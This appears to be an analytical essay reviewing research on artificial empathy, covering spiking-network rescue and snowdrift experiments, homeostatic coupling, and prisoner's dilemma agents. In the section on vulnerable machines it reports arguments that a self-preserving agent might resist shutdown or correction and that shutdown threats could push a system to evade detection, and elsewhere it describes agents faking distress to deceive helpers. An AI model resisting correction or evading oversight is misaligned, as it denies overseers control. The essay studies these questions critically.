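Agent A has a goal of its own, worth 10 points, and loses 1 point for every step. Agent B wanders near danger and turns red at an unpredictable moment. If A reaches a second square, the altruistic goal, B turns green again and the shared distress ends. A then still has to reach its own goal, and it loses points for the extra steps.

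In one run, a fully empathic A was very close to its own goal when B turned red. A turned back, went to the altruistic goal and then returned. In another run, an A without empathy was two squares from the altruistic goal and four from its own, but still ignored B.

Zhao and colleagues varied the empathy level by adding inhibitory inputs to A's emotion neurons, and measured it by their firing rate. They trained A for 2,000 episodes and counted the rescues in every ten episodes.

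| Empathy level | Rescues per ten episodes, late in training |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

How often A helped also depended on its distance from the altruistic goal, except at empathy levels of 80% or more, where A helped almost regardless of distance. At middle levels, A helped much less often as the distance grew, and at the lowest levels, it helped only occasionally, when the goal was close.

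Zhao and colleagues conclude that empathy has to exceed a threshold before an agent will sacrifice its own interests. They compare their result with a study by Hu and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave more weight to altruism in their decisions.

The empathy level scales the reward for helping. With more inhibition, the emotion neurons fire less and suppress the dopamine neurons less, so the end of the distress produces a smaller jump in the dopamine signal. An agent at 10% gets a smaller reward for a rescue than an agent at 95%, but the same penalty for each step. Any reward-driven agent would help less under those conditions. In Hu and colleagues' study, the questionnaire and the decisions were measured separately, so they could have turned out to be unrelated. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues define their agent's "altruistic preference" as the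 empathic reward divided by the total reward, which has to rise when the empathic reward does.

The threshold also depends on the designers' choices. A began to help when its altruistic preference exceeded 0.473. If the task reward in that fraction is the 10 points for A's own goal, the empathic reward has to be about 9 points. The designers set the multiplier at 30, so the dopamine neurons' firing rate has to jump by 0.3 to produce that reward. With a multiplier of 60, a jump of 0.15 would have been enough, and some of the agents that ignored B would probably have rescued it.

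The experiment shows that an agent can learn to associate a colour with its own distress and then, when it sees that colour on another agent, make a detour that its task reward would never have justified. But a hand-written reward for turning B green would produce the same detour, and neither Zhao and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues varied the agent's past experience. If the detour depends on that experience, an agent that had never turned red itself, or had turned blue when it was in danger, should ignore a red neighbour.

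### The snowdrift game

Zhao and colleagues also tested the model in a game where several agents could help. They adapted it from *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose version had four agents and six snowdrifts on a grid. Zhao and colleagues used three agents and ten drifts. When an agent clears a drift, all three agents receive 6 points and the one that cleared it loses 4.

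The remover therefore gains a net 2 points for each drift it clears, and each of the other agents gains 6. Every agent does best if another one clears the snow, but clearing a drift is still better than leaving it there. Helping in this game is not a net sacrifice, unlike in the rescue task. The drifts put all the agents in distress at the start, and clearing one also causes the remover some distress, which the others can pick up.

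The researchers compared their model with a plain DQN, Empathic DQN, and two methods that alter the reward. Empathic DQN averages the agent's own values with those it would have in the other agent's place.

One of these is inequity aversion. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics and adapted it to games that unfold over many steps. In its original form, it gives agent i the utility

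Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where N is the number of agents, r is an agent's reward, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α penalises agent i for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt. Rewards in a longer game arrive at different times, so their agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

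Envy can discourage an agent from clearing snow. An agent that clears one drift gets 2 points while the other two get 6 each, so with three agents the envy term subtracts 4α. If α is above 0.5, the agent is better off leaving the drift alone. Hughes and colleagues had their strongest results with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05, but their agents could fine one another, which gave the envious ones a way to discourage free-riding. Huang and colleagues describe no fines in their snowdrift game. In Hughes and colleagues' game about cleaning a polluted water supply, where some agents must also work for everyone's benefit, guilt increased cooperation but envy did not. How well inequity aversion works in the snowdrift game therefore probably depends on the two weights.

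The other method is reward sharing. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − α) · Rᵢ + α · Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own reward, Rⱼ is its partner's, and α is the coupling weight. At α = 0.5, the agent counts both equally. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, agents maximise the average reward of the group. Clearing a drift then brings each of the three agents (2 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4.67 points, whoever does it, so no agent gains by waiting for another.

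| Agents | Drifts cleared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| DQN | 4.28 |
| Empathic DQN | 4.59 |
| Inequity aversion | 6.2 |
| Reward sharing | 6.71 |
| Zhao and colleagues' model, 100% empathy | 8.53 |
| The same model, 75% empathy | 8.42 |
| The same model, 50% empathy | 4.60 |
| The same model, 25% empathy | 1.27 |
| The same model, 0% empathy | 0.29 |

Zhao and colleagues take the figure of about 8.5 as evidence that their model promotes altruism better than the alternatives, but the results at lower empathy levels weaken that conclusion. With its empathy switched off, the spiking network clears 0.29 drifts, while the plain DQN, which also has no empathy, clears 4.28. If empathy were the only relevant difference between the methods, these two figures would be about the same. The spiking network matches the plain DQN only at an empathy level of around 50%. Because the methods also differ in their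 learning algorithms, the comparison cannot show how much of the model's lead comes from empathy and how much from the algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the inaction of agents with little empathy to free-riding, in which each agent waits for the others to clear the snow. But when nobody else clears any, an agent can earn 2 points per drift by clearing it, and a selfish agent that learned well would discover this. Huang and colleagues' own self-interested agents, which infer what the others are trying to do and plan accordingly, came close to the highest possible average reward in the six-drift game. A group can evidently clear nearly all the snow without its members caring about one another.

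The way Zhao and colleagues switch off empathy may partly explain the result. They inhibit the agent's emotion neurons, which respond to its own distress as well as another agent's. Since the snowdrifts distress every agent from the start, inhibiting those neurons may remove a selfish reason to clear snow along with the empathic one.

Reward sharing probably also falls short because of how its agents learn, since the shared reward gives them an incentive to clear all ten drifts. When Huang and colleagues combined reward sharing with a different learning algorithm, it came second only to their own method, and its main weakness was poor coordination when one drift was left. The agents in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also nearly reached the maximum in a six-drift game. They give part of their reward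 to others who have benefited them and use no distress signal.

Two more experiments would separate the effect of Zhao and colleagues' empathic reward from that of their spiking network. Training a DQN with the empathic reward would show what that reward adds to an ordinary learner, and training the spiking network with shared rewards would show whether empathy does better than simply sharing rewards.

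Zhao and colleagues also limited how much of the grid the agents could see. When the view shrank from the full eight-by-eight grid to three by three squares, fully empathic agents cleared 6.79 drifts instead of 8.53. The researchers attribute this to agents no longer noticing one another's distress, but a narrow view also hides snowdrifts, which could also explain the drop. Agents at 50% empathy did better with a restricted view, clearing 6.00 drifts with a five-by-five view and 4.91 with three by three, compared with 4.60 with the full grid. The researchers suggest that these agents base their decisions on what the others do, and that seeing less of the others makes them more independent.

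### Exploitation and faked distress

An agent that reliably responds to others' distress is easy to take advantage of. Zhao and colleagues paired agents with different empathy levels in the snowdrift game. Fully empathic agents kept clearing drifts whether or not their partner cooperated, and agents without empathy almost never cleared any. When the two are paired, the empathic agent earns 2 points for each drift it clears, while its partner earns 6.

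Agents at 75% empathy adapted to their partners. They left more of the work to a fully empathic partner. With a partner at 50%, they tended to wait until it had cleared a drift and shown distress before clearing one themselves. When the partner hardly ever cleared snow, they worked almost as much as a fully empathic agent.

Peysakhovich and Lerer had already warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent when their interests conflict. Albarracin and colleagues found this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. When one agent had much more empathy than the other, the less empathic agent systematically exploited it. Exploitation is more serious there than in the snowdrift game, because an agent that cooperates alone earns 0 points per round when it could earn 1 by refusing too, while an agent that clears the snow alone still gains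 2 points per drift.

An agent can also fake a distress signal. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the rescue task with A at 95% empathy. B pretended to be in distress half the time, and after each rescue it kept wandering and got into distress again. Each of the ten trials ended when A reached its own goal or after 100 steps.

| Condition | Real rescues | Deceived rescues | Own goals reached | Average cost to A |
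|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive B, no defence | 124 | 63 | 4 | −60.9 |
| Deceptive B, with perspective-taking | 12 | 0 | 10 | −10.8 |
| Honest B | 10 | 0 | 10 | −12.0 |

Without a defence, A reached its own goal in only four of the ten trials. A third of its 187 rescues were responses to faked distress. The rest were responses to real distress, so A spent much of its time helping an agent that kept returning to danger. The reward contains no signal for when A has helped enough.

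The defence combines affective with cognitive empathy. Before responding to the colour red, A considers what B can perceive from its position and compares this with the surroundings in which A has been in distress. If they do not match, A treats the signal as false. With this check, A was no longer deceived into rescuing B and reached its goal every time.

The number of real rescues also fell, from 124 to 12. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to A reaching its goal sooner, which ended the trial before B could get into trouble as often. This is plausible, but they do not report how often A ignored an agent that really was in distress. That figure matters because the check relies on A's own experience, so A would dismiss real distress as faked if it had no visible cause or a cause A had never encountered. The check also does not guard against an agent that deliberately walks into real danger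 to attract help.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence worked because the deception was crude and easy to detect, and that more sophisticated deception would be harder to counter. In their test, the deceiver showed distress in places where nothing could have caused it. A more sophisticated deceiver would show distress only when it was beside a hazard. The researchers still regard combining emotional and cognitive empathy as the natural way to defend an agent.

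Kong and colleagues protect their agents differently, by making generosity depend on how the other agent behaves. The giver compares how valuable the other agent's last action was to it with the average value of the actions that agent could have taken instead. The further the action is above this average, the larger the share of reward the other agent receives. If the action is below the average, the other agent receives nothing. In a game where agents collect apples but somebody has to clean up waste so that more will grow, the giver shared more with an agent that always cleaned than with one that only collected apples. A free-rider therefore gains little from such an agent. But this rule rewards others for being useful, so a person trapped in a vat, who can do nothing for the agent, would receive nothing.

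### The robot demonstration

Zhao and colleagues also ran their model on two small humanoid Nao robots. Only the blue robot had the empathy network. The demonstration builds on *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (2022), in which Feng and Zeng wanted robots to have a form of pain so that they could learn to protect themselves.

The blue robot first moved its arm freely, which counted as its normal state. A person then forced the arm to bend, which represented an irreversible injury in the model, and the network learned to associate the arm's joint signals with pain. When a person later bent the red robot's arm, the researchers fed the same joint signals directly into the perception neurons of the blue robot's network. The network's pain neurons fired, and the blue robot said "Stop it!"

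Zhao and colleagues state that the blue robot's input was a shared first-person observation and did not come from vision, so the robot did not recognise by sight that anything had happened to the red one. Its network received the same signals as if someone had bent the blue robot's own arm, and it reacted as it had learned to. The demonstration shows that the learned association can run on a physical robot, but it omits the step in which the grid-world agent reads another agent's colour.

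The "rescue" was also much simpler than the one in the grid world. Zhao and colleagues reduced it to a distress call, "Stop it!", so the blue robot had no goal of its own to give up and lost nothing by speaking. A robot would also make the same call if its own arm hurt.

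## Knowing about a need compared with being moved by it

Zhao and colleagues' agent helps a red neighbour because the colour triggers distress in the agent itself. Another agent could register the neighbour's distress and remain unmoved, and several neuroscientists think such agents would be dangerous. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and others argued in *Science Robotics* that most work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They want machines to be vulnerable themselves and to share in what happens to others. As Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio thinks an empathic AI has to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

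This proposal gives a machine something of its own to lose and links its welfare to the welfare of others. Later experiments let researchers ask which of these leads to helping.

### Something to lose

Kingson Man and Damasio make the case for vulnerable machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Living things survive by homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and energy within the range life requires. They argue that an intelligent agent should likewise aim to preserve itself, because otherwise it is unclear whose goals it is pursuing. In their view, feeling comes from this self-regulation. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair, which move an organism to fix it.

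Crable describes a machine with internal variables that would stand for its "integrity" or "health", and the machine would act to keep them balanced. Undesired actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it. But somebody has to decide which actions are undesired, so a machine could be vulnerable in this way and still be following a list of rules that its designers wrote.

Self-preservation also gives no obvious reason to care about anyone else. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to supply one in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. An embodied agent is part of the world it acts on, so events can damage its sensors, limbs or decision-making, sometimes irreversibly. To survive, it should keep as many options open as it can. The researchers measure this by "empowerment", the agent's capacity to influence the variety of future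 states, which falls to zero when the agent can no longer act. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it may do better in the long run if they stay alive and capable.

This is an argument for instrumental helping, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call "instrumentally valuable". The argument gives the agent no reason to free a stranger who will never be useful to it. They also suggest that an agent may come to treat a partner as part of itself, because the boundary of the self depends on what the agent can predict and coordinate with. That would be closer to caring about the partner for its own sake, but it favours reliable partners, and people in trouble are often unreliable.

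One cited simulation seems to show help arising without any aim of helping. An agent that maximised the variety of its own future actions and states gave up some of its freedom, which let a "pet" move about more, when its description of the world included the pet's states. The pet's movements then presumably added to the variety the agent was maximising, and if so, the design already linked the agent's objective to the pet's movements.

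Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares priorities with people. They offer no experiment to support either point. Crable notes that threatening an AI system with shutdown could give it an incentive to evade detection, and a system built to protect its own existence would have a stronger incentive to do so.

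### Rewards for keeping a body in balance

Man and the roboticist Naoto Yoshida tested the link between agents with homeostatic reinforcement learning. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, give each agent an internal energy level and a set point, the level it should stay near. The drive D measures how far the agent is from the set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

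r(t+1) = β · ( D(t) − D(t+1) )

β only sets the scale of the reward. In one of their environments, the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level and β is 100. Each step uses 0.003 of energy, and a meal adds 0.1. An agent at −0.5 that eats moves to −0.403, so its drive falls from 0.250 to 0.162 and it earns 8.8 points. An agent that eats at the set point overshoots to 0.097 and loses 0.9 points. Eating therefore earns more when the agent is hungry, and overeating reduces its reward, although the designers wrote no separate rule for either.

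To couple two agents, Yoshida and Man add the partner's drive to the agent's own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

The coupling weight w is 0.5, so giving the meal to a partner at −0.5 now earns the agent about 4.4 points, half of what the partner gains. An agent at −0.2 would earn only 2.9 by eating the meal itself, so it does better to pass the food on. With this weight, and ignoring the effort of carrying food, passing brings the higher immediate reward once the partner's shortfall is roughly twice the agent's own.

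The coupled agent receives its own homeostatic reward plus half of the reward that its partner would receive for the same step. Apart from the overall scale, this is the reward sharing of Peysakhovich and Lerer with a third of the weight on the partner. The biological vocabulary describes where the two rewards come from and doesn't change the rule for combining them.

### Four conditions and three environments

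The simplest experiment is based on primatologist Frans de Waal's observation that brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one can reach it. One agent, the Possessor, can eat a piece of food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. A High agent that gets no food has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to Low at each step, and a Low agent stays Low until it eats.

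Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

Across 20 training runs of each version, Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their Partners soon failed. In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor kept both agents from failing for long periods.

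The coupled agents' choice follows from the drive values. Drive is 3.00 in a Low state and 0.05 in a High state, so a recovery is worth 2.94 to the agent that recovers and 1.47 to a coupled Possessor when the Partner recovers. If both are Low, the Possessor gains more by eating first. If only the Partner is Low, passing gains the Possessor 1.47 but carries a one-in-ten risk of losing 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29.

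Observing the Partner's state made the help better targeted. Possessors in the full condition passed food more often when the Partner was Low than those in the affective condition did. An affective Possessor could not tell when its Partner was hungry, so it passed food in excess. "Affective" is a strange name for this condition, because the trained Possessor gives out of learned habit and does not share its Partner's state. In this environment, the Partner's state affects the Possessor only through the reward during training, and after training an affective Possessor receives no information about its Partner.

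The other two environments require more work from the helper. In one, the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a Partner confined at the other end. In the other, both agents move around an open field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can no longer move, and random accidents also reduce agents to that level. A stranded agent reaches −1 and fails after about 300 steps unless its partner brings food. The results followed the same pattern in both environments, again with 20 runs per condition. Without coupling, no agents learned to help.

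These results count against vulnerability as the source of care. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable agent as one that becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. The agents in the field fit this definition because they lose the ability to move, but without coupling they left their partners stranded.

### When the partner's failure ends the episode

An episode in these experiments ends when either agent fails, so a selfish agent might feed its partner just to keep the episode running. Yoshida and Man's reward weakens this incentive but does not remove it. In the food-sharing environment, a Possessor that always eats stays High, so its drive never changes and its reward is zero at every step. It therefore loses nothing when its Partner fails and the episode ends. If each agent had instead received a point for every step it survived, a selfish Possessor would have had a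 reason to keep its Partner alive, and observing the Partner's energy might have been enough to produce help.

Agents in the field have another selfish reason to help, since an agent that has an accident will need its partner to feed it. But accidents are rare, with a chance of 0.0005 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Given both the chance and the delay, an agent's own next accident has about 5% of the weight it would have if it happened now. The coupling gives the partner's present need 50% of the weight of the agent's own. The uncoupled agents' failure to help in the field is therefore weak evidence about what selfish agents would do if repayment came sooner.

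### Learning to read the partner's state

The coupled agents described so far had direct access to their partner's energy, as in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man's earlier version of the study. The 2025 version adds experiments in which each agent has an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The Possessor trains a second network, the decoder, to estimate its own energy from its own expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses the result in place of the Partner's true energy.

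This is self-experience as Tong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues use the term, but these researchers also ran a control that the other two studies lack. They compared a trained decoder with one that kept its random starting values and so had learned nothing from the agent's own states. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of squares, over 20 runs. Cells with two figures cover two versions, one in which the Possessor observed the Partner's raw expression and one in which it observed the decoded energy.

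| Decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the agent's own states | 356 and 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 and 2,812 |
| Untrained | 368 and 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

In the full condition, training the decoder more than doubled survival. In the affective condition, the difference was smaller and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. In the cognitive condition, a good decoder made no difference because the reward did not depend on the decoder's output.

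Yoshida and Man did not expect an untrained decoder to help, and in the food-sharing environment it didn't. They suspect it helped in the row of squares because energy levels there are continuous. A random network's output still changes when the Partner eats, so in some runs it may reward feeding by luck, which would also fit the wide spread of the results. Self-experience makes the estimate of the other's need more accurate, but a rough substitute is sometimes enough.

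As with the colour red in Zhao and colleagues' model, the decoder works only because both agents express their states in the same way.

### An agent small enough to take apart

A trained network is hard to inspect, so the independent engineer Aishik Sanyal rebuilt the comparison with an agent that does not learn. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, specified every part of the controller by hand. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one that leaves its own predicted internal state in the best condition. Its distress is

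d = d_self + λ · d_other

where each term is the amount by which an agent's energy falls short of a set point.

In a one-step task, the Possessor has an energy level of 0.55 and one item of food, and its partner has an energy level of 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the best action switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. In a longer task, the Possessor has to collect food at one end of a corridor, cross a hazard and deliver the food at the other end. With coupling, it did this in nine steps, but without coupling it ate the food itself, even when it could observe its partner's energy level.

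| Task | Coupling | Possessor's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Off | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One step | On | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor | Off | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | On | 0.605 | 0.27 |

The Possessor loses energy by helping in both tasks, so helping meets the behavioural test of a real sacrifice. The rate of helping was always either 0 or 100%. Sanyal repeated each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical results because nothing in the tasks is random. The repetitions therefore do not measure how reliable the effect would be in a less predictable world.

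Sanyal then tested the effect of damaging the coupling. A sham lesion, which leaves the coupling working, did not affect helping. Helping disappeared in both tasks when Sanyal switched the coupling off or fed the channel an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The effect of the incorrect value shows that the agent was responding to its partner's actual condition, not just to an extra number in its calculations. Sanyal also removed the incentive that Yoshida and Man had left in place. The partner's death does not end the Possessor's episode, and the agent gets no bonus for novelty or progress that might have drawn it towards the partner by accident.

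Sanyal argues that this is more than a renamed social reward, because the partner's distress alters the agent's internal regulation and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is thin, because one of the score's four components, body-budget error, is the coupled distress d multiplied by −0.4. The agent's score therefore falls by 0.4λ for each unit of the partner's shortfall, just as it would if the designer had written in a penalty for the partner's hunger. The other components make the partner's influence on the agent's choice less direct, however. At λ = 0.95, two of them still favoured eating, and the agent passed the food because doing so lowered its predicted arousal.

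Coupling did not always lead to help. Sanyal varied the metabolic load, which sets how much energy the agents use and how much they get from food. Under a low load, the agent in the corridor helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1, but under a medium or high load it never helped. The threshold of 0.91 therefore applies only to one starting position in one task. An observer who saw only the high-load runs could not tell a coupled agent from an indifferent one.

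### How much concern cooperation takes

In the food-sharing tasks, the partner is passive. Albarracin and colleagues used the iterated prisoner's dilemma to study what happens when the partner can also choose. In each round, two agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

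Their agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that quantity is the expected payoff with its sign reversed, plus a term for information in some versions, so the choice can be worked out with payoffs alone. An agent with coupling weight λ values an outcome at

(1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · partner's payoff

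If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 for any λ, because both get 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ). Cooperating is better when 3 > 5(1 − λ), which means λ exceeds 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when λ exceeds 0.2.

An agent therefore needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. By cooperating, it gives up 2 points to give a cooperator 3, but only 1 point to give a defector 4. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, the threshold of concern is (p + 1) / 5.

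Albarracin and colleagues calculate a threshold of λ = 0.420 for two agents with equal concern. This is slightly above 0.4 because their approximation lets the partner's predicted response depend on the agent's own move. The partner is predicted to cooperate with 88.1% probability if the agent cooperates and 99.8% if the agent defects. The agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises gradually around the threshold, and mutual cooperation rises most steeply at 0.451. In simulations without learning about the partner, both agents cooperated in 1.5% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 28.5% at 0.4 and 82.9% at 0.5, which fits the calculation well.

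The boundary is less stable when the two agents have different weights, and its position evidently depends on details of the set-up. With the partner's weight fixed at 0.7 and the other agent's at 0.2, both agents cooperated in about 49% of rounds in one set of simulations and 1.8% in another.

These weights are on a different scale from those in the food-sharing studies, where the partner's weighted distress is added to the agent's own, which counts in full. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 puts 33% of the total on the partner, and Sanyal's switching point of 0.91 puts 48% on it. The tasks differ too much for these figures to suggest a common threshold, but none of these agents had to value its partner above itself to help.

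The agents in the prisoner's dilemma have no energy level, no body and nothing that could fail, yet they cooperate once λ is high enough. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents were vulnerable but did not help. In these designs, vulnerability is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping. It may still be useful for learning what harm is, as the decoder experiment suggests, but it does not motivate the agent to act.

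Albarracin and colleagues also tried negative weights. An agent that wanted its partner to do badly defected in 100% of rounds, and a merely selfish agent defected in 99.9%, so defection rates in this game don't distinguish malice from indifference. Agents that valued their partner's payoff and wanted to lose points themselves cooperated in every round, so full cooperation can come from a wish for self-harm as well as from concern.

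### Why observation alone produced no help

All three studies conclude that knowing about another's need does not lead to help unless that need is part of the agent's own objective. Albarracin and colleagues tested this by giving selfish agents a learned model of their partner's behaviour. Pairs of these agents never cooperated with each other and defected together in 96% of rounds. Pairs with the same model and a λ of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. Even near the threshold, at λ = 0.4, learning about the partner increased cooperation only from 46.9% to 52.8%.

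But the selfish agents were almost bound to defect, because at λ = 0 defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. They looked only one round ahead, so defecting would have been their best choice even if they had predicted the partner's move perfectly. Likewise, Yoshida and Man show before any training that a Possessor interested only in its own energy should always eat. Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to 0 removes the only path by which information about the partner could influence the agent's choice.

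The negative result is therefore partly true by construction. It shows that an agent will not give up anything for an outcome that its objective does not count. Observation can still support helping when helping is in the helper's own interest, because knowing about the other lets the helper see that it is.

The prisoner's dilemma provides a case. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. A completely selfish agent that plans two rounds ahead, and predicts this correctly, compares four plans:

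| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The agent's best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. When that round arrives, it plans again and reaches the same plan, so it keeps cooperating without giving any weight to its partner's payoff.

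Albarracin and colleagues' results on planning support the same conclusion, although the agent they tested against tit-for-tat had a λ of 0.3. Planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised its cooperation rate from 47% to 95%. When two agents with equal concern for each other played, cooperating now brought little cooperation later, and planning further ahead slightly reduced the cooperation rate, from 53% to 46% at λ = 0.4. Planning further ahead made the agents more responsive to the incentives their partner created. Albarracin and colleagues accept that reputation, a choice of partners or a lasting relationship might allow patient self-interest to produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in their model.

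Huang and colleagues' self-interested agents, which cleared nearly all the snow in the snowdrift game, are another example. The food-sharing experiments could include such a case if the Partner, when well fed, produced extra food for both agents. A Possessor in the cognitive condition should then learn to feed the Partner, and should stop once the extra food no longer reached the Possessor.

Part of the shared conclusion still holds. Coupling can lead agents to learn for themselves to help another, even when helping takes several steps, requires them to give something up, and depends on estimating the other's need. Observing the other then lets them direct the help to where it is needed. None of these experiments provides evidence on whether a coupled agent has to feel anything.

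### Concern that a partner can exploit

The ability to predict others did not make a selfish agent more harmful in this game, so the charge that cognitive empathy makes machines sociopathic also needs some correction. An agent with a λ of 0.6 earned 4.99 points less per round than a selfish opponent that modelled its partner, and the gap was the same against a selfish opponent without that model. The model made no difference because always defecting requires no insight. Prediction would presumably matter more where exploiting someone takes skill, as it does in fraud.

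Being able to predict its partner did not protect the concerned agent either. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated in nearly every round, earning 0 while the partner earned 5. This follows from the one-round calculation. At λ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1 point more to the agent than defecting if the partner is certain to cooperate, and 2 points more if the partner is certain to defect. The agent's preference for cooperating therefore gets stronger as it becomes more confident that its partner will defect.

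A fixed coupling weight (λ) therefore doesn't account for whether the other agent is taking advantage. Albarracin and colleagues suggest making λ depend on how much concern the partner seems to have, so that an agent could withdraw from a persistent exploiter and respond more generously to a partner that reciprocates. This rule would have the same weakness as Kong and colleagues' conditional generosity, which gives nothing to those who cannot give anything back.

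The partner model in the prisoner's dilemma infers concern from a partner's past choices to cooperate or defect. Yoshida and Man's Partner is confined to one end of the row and cannot act, so it would leave no such record. An agent that waited for evidence of goodwill before feeding it would let it starve.

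## Why a learned reward model might respond to others' feelings, and why that might not last

Yoshida and Man's agents helped a partner only when the designers had made the partner's distress count in the agents' own evaluation. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that designers may not have to add this link, because an agent that learns to predict its own rewards could begin responding to others' feelings as a side effect. Millidge describes the argument as speculative, and the debate about it has been mostly theoretical.

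An animal or robot in a complicated world meets too many situations to learn from experience how rewarding each one is. It therefore needs a world model, which turns what it perceives into an internal representation (a long list of numbers describing the situation), and a reward model, which predicts the reward from that representation. The reward model learns from situations the agent has been in, then estimates the reward in new ones, including those the agent only imagines while planning.

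A good world model reuses its concepts. Millidge estimates that an agent with one concept of injury for itself and a separate one for everyone else would need at least twice the storage and twice the data. The representations of "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" should therefore be similar. If a reward model has learned that the first situation is bad, and it produces similar outputs for similar inputs, it will predict that the second is bad too. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy", although the prediction is wrong for an agent whose reward is purely selfish.

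### From the agent's own injury to someone else's

A toy example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −10 whenever it is injured. Its world model has a feature called "injury", which is active when anyone is injured, and a feature called "mine", which is active only when the injury is the robot's own. The reward model gives each feature a weight, initially 0, and predicts the reward by adding up the weights of the active features. After each event, it subtracts its prediction from the actual reward and adds a fifth of the difference to the weight of each active feature.

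The robot's own injuries activate both features, so their weights fall together until each is −5 and the prediction is −10. When the robot first sees another robot get hurt, only the "injury" feature is active, so the reward model predicts −5. A robot that plans by predicted reward would give up as much as 5 points of reward to prevent the other's injury, although nobody programmed a penalty for injuries to others.

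The size of the response depends on how much the two representations have in common. Millidge therefore expects an agent to respond more strongly to others that resemble it, and notes that people empathise less with more distantly related species. More capable models might respond to a wider range of others, but they might also draw finer distinctions.

The argument applies only to agents that must learn what is rewarding. Millidge contrasts them with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly and, in this account, can look up the reward of any situation. AIXI would have excellent cognitive empathy, because predicting people requires modelling their minds, but would use it only to pursue its own goals.

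As evidence, Millidge cites rats that become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, and rats that refuse to pull a food lever if it shocks another rat. These findings fit the argument, but also fit a separate mechanism that evolved for social life, such as an innate dislike of another rat's squeals.

### Why further learning should remove the response

When the robot sees another robot get hurt, its reward model predicts a loss of 5 points, but the robot loses none. Training then adjusts the model to correct this error. The table continues the example, alternating between injuries to the robot and injuries it observes.

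| Training so far | Prediction for own injury | Prediction for observed injury |
|---|---|---|
| Own injuries only | −10.00 | −5.00 |
| 10 more of its own and 10 observed | −9.37 | −1.68 |
| 50 more of its own and 50 observed | −9.98 | −0.05 |

The weight moves from "injury" to "mine", and the robot stops responding to the other's injury.

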